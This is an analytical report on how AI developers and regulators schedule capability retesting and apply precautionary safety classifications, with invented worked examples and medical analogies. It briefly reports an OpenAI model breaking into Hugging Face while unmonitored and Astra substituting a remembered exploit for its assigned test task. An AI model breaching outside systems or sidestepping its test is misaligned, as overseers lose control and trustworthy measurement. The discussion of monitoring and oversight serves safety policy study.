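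The same figures can be used to check the change from three months to six. At threefold a year, post-training enhancements are worth a factor of 3^(1/4), or 1.3, in three months and 3^(1/2), or 1.7, in six. Just before its next test was due, a model could have grown by

4 × 1.3 = 5.3 times under the three-month rule,

4 × 1.7 = 6.9 times under the six-month rule.

The old sixfold buffer would have covered the first but not the second. By these estimates, a longer interval needed a larger buffer, but Anthropic removed the fixed buffer in the same revision, arguing that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say precisely how large it should be. That is true, but it is also a reason to be cautious about waiting longer between tests.

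Anthropic replaced the fixed number with judgement. Testers had to leave some headroom in case somebody stole the model or modified it through Anthropic's fine-tuning service in the months after the test. They also had to forecast informally how much elicitation would improve before the next round. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. This provision is sensible because models with the smallest margins are tested again sooner.

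### A late test and some weak ones

When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it also reviewed how well it had followed the first version. It found that it had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, having used the extra time to improve its elicitation. It had also left basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting or taking the best of several answers, out of some evaluations. In one domain, it hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer because it couldn't confidently predict one with its methods, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions instead.

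Anthropic replied that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. It thought substantial under-elicitation was unlikely, and that it did not need a precise buffer while capabilities still improved fairly smoothly with scale. It said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

The reply is convincing about the late test, since three days of post-training progress, at threefold a year, amounts to about 1%. It is less convincing about the missing techniques. Project Zero's rerun of a hacking benchmark showed that tests without such techniques can miss most of a model's ability, even when run on time. Anthropic's remedies were to track gaps in elicitation systematically and to lengthen the interval so that teams would be less rushed. Tracking the gaps addresses the problem directly, but a longer interval helps only if teams use the extra months for better elicitation.

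### Reports every three to six months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 2026, no longer contains the fourfold trigger or the six-month clock for enhancements, which appear only in its change log under October 2024. In the entry for version 3.0, published in February 2026, Anthropic calls that version a comprehensive rewrite but does not explain why it dropped the trigger.

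Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. These internal models include, at a minimum, every model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication.

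Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of a model in two cases:

- It publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has analysed in public. It then has 30 days to publish.

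The reports cover more than the old assessments did. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund welcome the inclusion of internal models and the explanation of why Anthropic chose to proceed, but they point out that the new system still relies largely on the company's own reporting.

The current policy is looser than the old one as a rule for retesting. The old rule gave a number for growth, while Anthropic decides what "significantly more capable" means. The 30 days for an internal model begin when Anthropic makes its determination, which may be some time after employees start using the model. Both cases also concern models that are new to the public or newly judged risky, so neither covers an old model that improves because of a better scaffold. That improvement has to wait for the next Risk Report. If it appears the day after a report's coverage date, the wait can be as long as seven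 months, because that report comes out 30 days after the coverage date and the next one six months later.

Anthropic wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than the documents it publishes with each model and to stay applicable for several months. It said it set the coverage date because this is difficult if staff must add last-minute changes, and its reason for the six-month interval is similar. But version 3.4, unlike version 2.2, doesn't require testers to leave headroom or forecast later gains, so it's unclear from the policy alone how a report will stay applicable.

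The policy does require Anthropic to look ahead for one capability, the automation of AI research. One way to meet the threshold for this capability is to "observe or expect" that progress in AI capabilities will double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. The company based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

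A trigger based on test results would have been late here. Zinner explains that by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind that progress is already over. Anthropic had conceded in an earlier filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. METR, an outside evaluator with access to the data, couldn't settle the timing either. It calculated from Anthropic's unredacted August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2, and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. A forecast can come earlier than a test result, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic has not said publicly which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

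### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The first frameworks of all three companies used growth in effective compute as a trigger for testing, but they set different thresholds. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

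The table applies these numbers to the invented model, assuming that a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points. The waiting times assume growth of about 12-fold a year, based on Anthropic's estimates excluding post-training.

| First rule | Growth before a test | Gain in score | Time to reach it | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2-fold | 6 points | About 3 months | No fixed interval |
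| Anthropic, 2023 | 4-fold | 12 points | Just under 7 months | 3 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6-fold | 16 points | About 9 months | 3 months |

The invented model is 16 points below its threshold, so a successor could have used up nearly all of that margin before Google DeepMind's compute trigger required a test. The company's three-month trigger would usually have required one sooner. OpenAI's trigger left the most room for error but would have required several rounds of testing for each new generation.

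Both companies dropped the fixed numbers in 2025. Google DeepMind said it would regularly test its most powerful models, along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. Its early-warning tests have an alert threshold set low enough to flag a model that could reach a dangerous level before the next round. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the threshold. Tying the threshold to the time between tests makes more sense than using a fixed interval, but the company doesn't define "regularly", so outsiders can't tell when a test is overdue.

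OpenAI's 2025 revision mostly ties new assessments to material changes. It covers new and updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold and that earlier safeguards don't already address. Examples include a new frontier model, a significantly more capable agent used only internally, and an existing model when OpenAI decides to release its weights or let customers fine-tune it. An incremental update also counts if it proves unexpectedly capable. The reviews that OpenAI now holds before internal and external deployment are further fixed points for assessment.

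With that revision, OpenAI also argued for more frequent tests that take less expert time. Reasoning models and better post-training let it improve its products without a major new training run, so a process that takes experts weeks can't keep up with every release. OpenAI therefore built automated tests that it can repeat often. A model that scores high enough on them may have reached a threshold, and experts can then investigate in more depth.

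Anthropic had concluded nearly the opposite from its own experience, that frequent tests left too little time for good ones. Both companies can be right, because automated tasks, unlike laboratory studies, can run every week. The risk in OpenAI's approach is that experts begin a more careful study only when the automated screen detects an ability, so they never study one that the screen misses. Running some of the careful studies on a fixed schedule, whatever the screen shows, would reduce that risk.

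The 2025 review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria, including how developers allow for post-training enhancements. Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% to 35%. These scores measure what a company has written down, not how well it tests, but the criterion on enhancements is still useful for judging the rules above. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed for later gains in three ways: the six-month clock, the headroom and the informal forecasts. If a framework promises only "regular" testing, a reader can't tell whether it allows for such gains.

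### What the laws require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a legal rule for retesting models. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models and uses most of the five kinds of trigger.

- A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the EU market.
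- Throughout the model's life, it must run lighter tests at trigger points that it sets itself, for example in terms of time, training compute, stage of development, user access or computation per answer.
- It must update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Examples include further post-training, new tools, more computation per answer, serious incidents and better methods of evaluation. The update is due within a reasonable time, or before release if the developer is making the change deliberately.
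- For its most capable models on the market, it must send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

A signatory need not send the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The exception for unchanged models is the weakest part of the rule, because a developer may not know whether capabilities have changed until it tests again.

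California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets deadlines mainly for disclosure.

| Duty under SB 53 | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report | Before or at the deployment of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the state |
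| Review the company's safety framework | At least once a year |
| Publish a material change to the framework | Within 30 days |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Some of these duties apply only to large developers, and none sets a date for repeating a capability test. The quarterly summary covers the assessments a developer has made, so a developer with no new assessments has little to summarise. SB 53 does require large developers to explain how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. Each company chooses its own definition but must make it public.

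New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it follows California's law closely. The main difference in timing is that developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Even with the shorter deadline, an incident report can prompt a new test only after something has gone wrong.

Companies can meet several of these duties with similar documents. Williams and Freund think the contents of Anthropic's Risk Reports are broadly consistent with California's quarterly summaries and the reports under the EU's code.

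*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that future legislation combine risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators with limits on how fast AI capabilities may advance. Slower progress would make every schedule for retesting more reliable, because less could change between tests. It would help less with scaffolds that outsiders build for models already available.

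### One year under three rules

To compare the rules, suppose one developer follows each in turn. It completes a full assessment of the invented model at the start of the year, gets a result of 34%, and offers the model through an API. Three things happen in the next 12 months.

At the end of month four, an outside group publishes the new search scaffold from the earlier example. Customers soon reach 45% with it, and by the end of month five they reach 51%, which is above the capability threshold. In month seven, the developer opens a fine-tuning service. In month nine, it finishes training a successor with four times the effective compute and wants to release it in month ten.

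The three rules come from Anthropic's 2025 policy, its 2026 policy and the EU's code. Neither Anthropic policy sets a threshold for cyberattacks, so the comparison treats the invented tasks as if they measured a capability that all three rules cover.

| Event | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4: an outsider's scaffold | The clock starts a full assessment in month 6 | The next Risk Report that covers it, in month 11 at the latest | An update soon after the developer learns of it; otherwise the report due in month 6 |
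| Month 7: a fine-tuning service | No automatic trigger; the clock runs out again in month 12 | The next Risk Report | A full assessment before the service opens, if the change is material |
| Month 9: a successor | A full assessment, ideally finished in month 10 | A separate analysis at release, if the developer judges it significantly more capable | A full assessment before release |

The scaffold in month four can trigger a new assessment only under the EU's code, and only if the developer is paying attention. Nobody inside the company has changed anything, so the developer has to read about the scaffold, notice a change in how customers use the model, or repeat its own tests with the new method. If it does none of these, it might also conclude that the model's capabilities haven't changed and use the exception to skip the report in month six.

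Version 2.2 is slower but more dependable. Its clock triggers an assessment in month six whether or not anyone has heard of the scaffold, and the assessment should be finished in month seven. By then customers will have been able to pass the threshold for about two months. Anthropic's original three-month clock would have done no better here, because it would have required tests in months three and six, and the scaffold appeared just after the first.

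The preliminary assessment in version 2.2 could have caught the change sooner if the developer had run it with the new scaffold. At 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the rise to 45% equals a factor of 10^(11/20), or 3.5, just under the fourfold trigger, and the rise to 51% equals a factor of 7, well above it. The developer would therefore have had to run the preliminary assessment twice, a few weeks apart.

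The developer might also object that its original assessment was never wrong. The test in version 2.2 was whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible enhancements, and the new scaffold was arguably a surprising advance. That defends the testers' work, but customers can still pass the threshold with the scaffold, and the safeguards don't match what those customers can do.

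Under version 3.4, the result depends on when the developer publishes the next Risk Report. If that report comes out at the end of month five with a coverage date just before the scaffold appeared, the following report can come as late as month eleven. The developer may include more recent information than the coverage date requires, and a careful developer would. A report in month six would have to cover the scaffold's release date, though the policy doesn't specify which scaffolds testers must try.

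All three rules handle the successor reasonably well, because the developer has to plan a new model. They differ most over the scaffold, the kind of change that matters most for a model already in use. A developer could close much of this gap by adding its own rule to rerun its screening test whenever an outsider publishes a method that greatly improves a comparable model, using that method in the test. At the $10 or so that AISI paid for an average run with a large token budget, 100 tasks would cost about $1,000. Adapting the scaffold would probably cost more in engineers' time, but far less than a full assessment. The developer could have known about the invented model's 45% within a week or two of publication.

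## Decisions made before the evidence is settled

A new assessment takes time and may still not show whether a model is above a capability threshold. Meanwhile, employees are using the model and customers are waiting for it. A developer can treat the model as if it were above the threshold, which is called precautionary classification.

A precautionary rule reverses the usual burden of proof. A developer adds safeguards unless tests show that its model isn't dangerous, instead of waiting until tests show that it is. The invented model, for example, scored 34% against a threshold of 50%. It satisfied the margin rule for three months but not for six, so a developer that wanted to rely on the result for six months would have to apply safeguards now.

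Companies word the rule differently. In 2025, Anthropic required stronger protections unless it had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" a threshold. In its framework from the same year, OpenAI promised to start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. A model with a 10% chance of being above the threshold would probably need safeguards under Anthropic's rule but not under OpenAI's. In practice, OpenAI has gone further than its wording requires.

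### Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. All its earlier models had level 2 protections, such as training to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and defences against opportunistic theft of the weights. Level 3 adds defences against sophisticated non-state attackers.

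Anthropic could release Opus 4 with level 3 protections because it had started preparing them early. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began this work when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't yet require them, because it thought the next models might. Without this preparation, it would have had to choose between releasing Opus 4 with weaker protections and delaying it.

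Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. A model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could, and it had never applied this classification before. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* points out that the system appeared riskier than earlier models on certain safety tests. OpenAI responded with stricter refusals and a system that flags suspicious requests for experts to review. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted the uncertainty but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such measures. *Risky Business*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommends the decision as an example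 for other developers.

In February 2026, OpenAI took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that the company treated as High in that category. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since.

In all three cases the developer kept the weights on its own servers, so it could relax the safeguards if the model proved harmless or tighten them if it didn't.

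### Astra in August 2026

Astra was a harder case because OpenAI suspected it of reaching the Critical level, at which safeguards have to begin during development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and write working attacks for them, at every level of severity and without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a complete new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

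OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, and it published no scores.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's judgement | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out Critical | Paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security controls; began monitoring all use of Astra with tools |
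| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | Still had many Astra workloads on hold; moved safety and alignment work to secure environments first |
| 28 August | No new announcement | Restarted its largest reinforcement learning run under the new requirements |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Announced a release with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities |
| 3 September | Unchanged | Published the test results and began the release |

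OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it confirmed the level. It had been waiting for a secure place to train the model, which it could build without knowing exactly how dangerous Astra was.

The restrictions allowed some work on Astra to continue. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before it had such a model, but it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. Astra work that met the new controls continued in the meantime. OpenAI could argue that those controls were the missing standard. It would have a poor argument if it claimed that the promise didn't cover a model it had not yet confirmed as Critical, because a precautionary classification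 is meant to apply the same rules as a confirmed one.

### The evidence that changed the judgement

OpenAI then ran more tests. One of the automated ones, ExploitBench, covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The agent gets a description of each flaw and must turn it into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

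That score was weak evidence, because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two unreported flaws, known as zero-days.

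The new benchmark ruled out memorisation as the main explanation. But most of its tasks began with a known flaw, while the Critical threshold is defined by unknown ones. The tests led by OpenAI's experts matched that definition more closely. The experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, both well protected, and asked it to break in. Astra could use the web and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of a task. The experts supervised for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas.

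Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, using flaws it had found itself. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

OpenAI doesn't say how much weight it gave each test. The expert-led tests probably mattered most, because they were the only internal ones in which Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in complete, well-protected products without help.

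Irregular, the outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest tasks, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's successes still count as evidence, because other methods might have worked where Irregular's failed, and Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet. But the failures leave some doubt about the word "many" in the definition. OpenAI's experts describe successful attacks on two products, so OpenAI still had to judge how far that ability extends.

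So OpenAI acted for 25 days on a suspicion that proved right. But a developer has to decide on a precaution before it has the test results, so it can't use them to judge whether to take it.

### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is above its capability threshold. If it is, releasing it without safeguards would do 50 units of harm. Safeguards would prevent 90% of that harm but do 1.5 units of harm themselves, mostly through lost sales and refusals of legitimate requests. The developer could also wait two months for better tests. The delay would do 2 units of harm, and the tests would detect 80% of dangerous models and, for simplicity, never give a false alarm.

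If the developer offers the model only through an API, it has three choices.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release now without safeguards | 0.1 × 50 | 5.0 |
| Wait, and add safeguards if the tests find danger | 2 + 0.08 × (1.5 + 5) + 0.02 × 50 | about 3.5 |
| Release now with safeguards | 1.5 + 0.1 × 5 | 2.0 |

In the second row, there is an 8% chance that the model is dangerous and the tests detect it. The developer then pays for safeguards, which reduce the harm to 5 units. There is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous and the tests miss it, which results in the full 50 units of harm.

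Safeguards now are clearly the cheapest choice, even though the model is probably harmless. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, safeguards prevent 45 × *p* units of harm on average, so they are worth their cost whenever

45 × *p* > 1.5, or *p* > 3.3%.

To justify safeguards, a developer therefore doesn't need definitive evidence, or even to think that danger is more likely than not. This reasoning supports what OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent if the possible harm was large compared with the burden of the safeguards. If the harm in the example were only 10 units, the expected loss would be lower without safeguards (1.0) than with them (1.6).

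Better tests wouldn't make waiting worthwhile here, because the delay alone causes as large a loss as releasing with safeguards. Even with a perfect test, the expected loss from waiting would be 2 + 0.1 × 6.5 = 2.65. The developer can run the same tests after release and remove the safeguards if the model turns out to be safe.

### When the weights are public

The answer changes if the developer plans to publish the model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, so we assume here that the safeguards prevent none of the harm.

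| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now with safeguards | 1.5 + 0.1 × 50 | 6.5 |
| Publish now without safeguards | 0.1 × 50 | 5.0 |
| Wait, and withhold the weights if the tests find danger | 2 + 0.02 × 50 | 3.0, plus the cost of withholding |

Safeguards are now the worst choice, because the developer pays for them and gets nothing in return. Waiting is the best of the three unless withholding is very expensive. If withholding the model costs *W* units, the developer pays that cost only in the 8% of cases in which the tests find danger, so waiting beats publishing at once when

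3.0 + 0.08 × *W* < 5.0, or *W* < 25.

A fourth choice is to keep the weights private for good, in which case the developer is certain to lose *W*. This is a smaller loss than waiting would bring if *W* is below about 3.3 units, so the developer should then never publish. Otherwise, it should test first.

Waiting for test results is more valuable when a release can't be reversed. A bad result that arrives two months after release is still useful if the model is offered through an API, but not if its weights have been published. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore needs the result before release, and a delay can be worthwhile even if it loses 2 units of value.

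The value of waiting also depends on how good the tests are. If they detect a share *d* of dangerous models, the loss from waiting is 2 + 5 × (1 − *d*), which is below 5.0 only if *d* is above 40%. A test of the model as the developer trained it could easily detect a smaller share, because attackers will fine-tune their copies. The 10% is probably also too low for published weights, since it has to account for methods developed in the years after release.

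Some hosted models are closer to this case than to the first. If the safeguards prevented only half the harm, releasing the API model with them would lead to a loss of 1.5 + 2.5 = 4.0. It would then be better to wait, and to withhold the model if the tests showed danger, for any *W* below 12.5. OpenAI made a similar choice in autumn 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

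### Fine-tuning a model to be dangerous

OpenAI's framework calls for testers to fine-tune a model if the company plans to release its weights. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. To imitate a capable attacker, its researchers trained the larger model to be as good as they could make it at biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version did not reach the framework's High level, and OpenAI released the models.

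OpenAI's researchers had more skill and computing power than most people who would download the weights, so they were a reasonable stand-in for many attackers.

But the study was limited to the methods available in 2025, so it supports claims about what most attackers could do soon after the release, and about later years only if the fine-tuned model was well below the threshold.

A developer that is unsure whether a hosted model is dangerous can apply the safeguards for a dangerous model and still release it. With an open-weight model, treating it as above the threshold would usually mean not publishing it. The developer therefore gives up much more by being cautious, and has a stronger reason to find that its model is safe. An outside team would be a useful check on the developer's study.

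### The cost of false alarms

If the chance of danger is 10%, nine out of ten models that receive safeguards don't need them. Across ten models with that level of risk, the safeguards in the API example would cost 15 units and prevent 45 units of harm on average, so the false alarms are worth accepting. But people who use the models for legitimate work bear much of the cost. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may slow or stop such work, including tasks that don't appear directly related to cybersecurity. If the misalignment monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review it and continue, but in the API the task stops.

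The harm done by safeguards is a particular problem in cybersecurity, because defenders need the same abilities as attackers. A company that can't use Astra to find flaws in its own software may leave them for an attacker with another model to exploit. In the example, waiting for the tests now becomes better than using safeguards once the safeguards do more than about 3.2 units of harm.

A developer can reduce this drawback without dropping the classification. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities, and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This only works if the company can tell defenders from attackers, which is presumably easier when the applicant is an established security firm than when it is an unknown volunteer.

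Failing to detect a dangerous capability can also cause harm. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. The burden of the monitoring OpenAI has since added looks small compared with the harm from that breach.

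### Classification without evidence

Rating ChatGPT agent "High" would be premature as a claim that the model is dangerous, because the company can't show that it is. A developer needs much less evidence to use the rating to decide on safeguards, as the 3.3% in the example shows, but it still needs some. Otherwise the developer would have to treat every model as High, and the tests would serve no purpose.

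The wording can also make it hard to hold a company to its promises. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has reached level 3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. If Anthropic had promised to do something once a model reached that level, people could argue either way about whether the release of Opus 4 triggered the promise. Companies could avoid this ambiguity by stating that a precautionary classification triggers every commitment that a confirmed one would.

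In a related criticism, AI Lab Watch says OpenAI's framework generally doesn't specify how certain the company must be that its safeguards work. Classifying a model cautiously adds little protection if weak safeguards are enough to meet the requirements.

A provisional label can also last indefinitely. OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT agent, and in September 2026, more than a year later, it was still applying the High label in biology as a precaution, this time to Astra. Astra scored above OpenAI's warning level on three of the four biology tests for High, but two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. On one of them, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the warning level of 80%, but its score rose to 90% because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model.

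That way of counting is sensible, but it adds a second precaution to the first. OpenAI says laboratory studies with people may eventually change its conclusion, but those studies are slow. A computer, by contrast, can check within minutes whether an attack on a browser worked, which helps explain why OpenAI settled Astra's cyber level in less than a month. Developers could at least name the study that would confirm or lift a precautionary classification and give a date for it.

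### Pressure from competitors

A careful developer may lose customers to a less careful one with little gain in safety. Suppose a competitor already offers an equally capable model without safeguards. Attackers can switch to it, so the first developer's safeguards might prevent only 20% of the harm instead of 90%. In the API example, the total loss from releasing with safeguards would then be 1.5 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.5, compared with 5.0 without them. With these numbers, safeguards have to prevent at least 30% of the harm to be worth using.

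OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

These conditions are better than a promise that the company would quietly break under pressure. But one careless company could still lower the standard for everyone if each of the others dropped to just above its level. The calculation also leaves out how a developer's choice affects its competitors, who may relax their safeguards when they see the developer relax its own.

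Common rules would deal with the problem more directly. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI has proposed that all developers be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The company said that its pause in September 2026 had hurt its competitive position. Competitive pressure therefore doesn't always prevent a pause, but a company that can accept that harm once may not be willing to accept it every few months.

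## Fields that wait for a stable condition: injury assessment and surgery

A precautionary classification can last indefinitely if nobody has decided when the evidence will be good enough to replace it. Two medical fields have tried to define that moment. Doctors who assess injuries wait until a patient's condition has settled before they rate the permanent damage. Surgeons who follow the IDEAL framework wait until they have stopped changing how they do a new operation before they test it against the old one. Waiting works fairly well for injuries, but in surgery the test has often come too late or not at all.

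### Maximum medical improvement

Workers' compensation in the United States pays people who get hurt at work. If an injury leaves permanent damage, part of the payment usually depends on how severe the damage is. More than 40 states rely on the American Medical Association's handbook for rating this damage, according to the association's overview of the handbook, *AMA Guides® to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment*.

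A doctor who rated an injury in the first week would mostly measure damage that will heal. The Guides therefore allow a rating only after the patient reaches maximum medical improvement (MMI). *Impairment, Disability & Residual Symptoms*, a trade-press article from MPA Media, describes MMI as the date from which doctors expect no further recovery or deterioration, although the condition may change somewhat over the years. The patient's condition has to be "unlikely to change substantially in the next year with or without treatment".

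This definition forecasts only the coming year, and it allows for small changes in that time. It also doesn't require the patient to have recovered. The Tennessee Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *What is an impairment rating and what is it used for* explains that a worker at MMI may still need physical therapy or pain management. According to Kaplan Software's *When are impairment ratings performed*, healing can take from days to months, and the clinical findings must show that the condition is "static and well stabilized".

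In Tennessee, the authorised treating physician decides when the worker has reached maximum medical improvement (MMI). Until then, the insurer in a typical state pays for treatment and replaces part of the worker's lost wages, commonly two-thirds. These temporary payments generally stop at MMI, so the insurer has a reason to want an early date and the worker has a reason to want a late one. Many states let either side reopen a case within a set period if the condition changes enough, unless they have permanently settled the claim.

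French law uses a similar concept, consolidation. An injury has consolidated when it has settled and become permanent, though not necessarily final, and the patient needs further treatment only to keep it from getting worse. The health insurance fund pays daily allowances until consolidation, then sets a rate of permanent incapacity with advice from its own doctors. It can change the rate later if the patient gets better or worse, and a relapse can restart the daily allowances. The definition of consolidation has no one-year horizon, unlike that of MMI, so the French system depends more on later revision.

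### One claim from injury to final rating

Suppose a warehouse worker who earns $900 a week tears a tendon in her shoulder. Her insurer pays for an operation and gives her $600 a week while she recovers. Every eight weeks, her doctor measures how far she can raise her arm.

| Weeks after the injury | Arm raises to | Gain since the last visit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60° | |
| 16 | 95° | 35° |
| 24 | 120° | 25° |
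| 32 | 128° | 8° |
| 40 | 130° | 2° |

At week 40, the doctor decides that she has reached MMI. The weekly payments stop, after a total of $24,000. The doctor rates her permanent impairment at 8%, and this invented scheme pays four weeks of benefit for each percentage point:

8 × 4 × $600 = $19,200.

If the doctor had assessed her stiff shoulder at week 16, the rating might have been 14%, for a payout of $33,600. The insurer would have paid $14,400 of that for damage that healed on its own over the next six months.

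A year later the repaired tendon tears again without a new accident. She applies to reopen the case within the scheme's time limit, and the weekly payments resume while she gets treatment. When her shoulder settles again, the doctor rates it at 12%, and she receives another 4 × 4 × $600 = $9,600. The rating at week 40 was still reasonable, because it was a forecast for about a year and the scheme had a way to correct it.

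The doctor relied on five measurements and on the recoveries of many other people who had the same operation, which show roughly when a shoulder stops improving.

Waiting works less well for a disease that keeps getting worse, because a patient with a scarred lung may never have a stable year. If a patient refuses an operation that would probably help, the doctor may have to determine MMI anyway, according to Kaplan Software. Ratings also depend on the edition of the AMA Guides. The Rhode Island Judiciary's *Decoding AMA Guides Digital Edition* lists six editions since 1971, with yearly updates to the sixth from 2021 to 2025. A law that uses the Guides therefore has to specify an edition, or the same shoulder injury could get two different ratings.

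### Surgeons who are still learning

*The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis of surgical randomised controlled trials* (Cook, 2009) describes two separate learning curves for a new operation. The profession improves the technique and its instruments, and each surgeon gets better at performing it. If researchers compare the new operation with an old one during this period, the results may mainly reflect the surgeons' inexperience.

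Suppose a new operation causes complications in 20% of a surgeon's first 20 patients and in 6% of later ones. The old operation, which every surgeon knows well, causes them in 10%. The result of a trial comparing the two then depends on how many of the new operations each surgeon performs in it.

| Each surgeon's part in the trial | Average complication rate of the new operation |
|---|---|
| 20 operations | 20% |
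| 40 operations | 13% |
| 200 operations | 7.4% |
| 40 operations, after 15 for practice | about 8% |

The new operation looks worse than the old one in the first two trials and better in the other two. Still, if most surgeons will perform the operation about 40 times in the next few years, 13% is what their patients can expect on average. Cook therefore recommends that a trial meant to guide ordinary practice include surgeons with typical experience, while a trial of whether the operation can work at all might include only experts.

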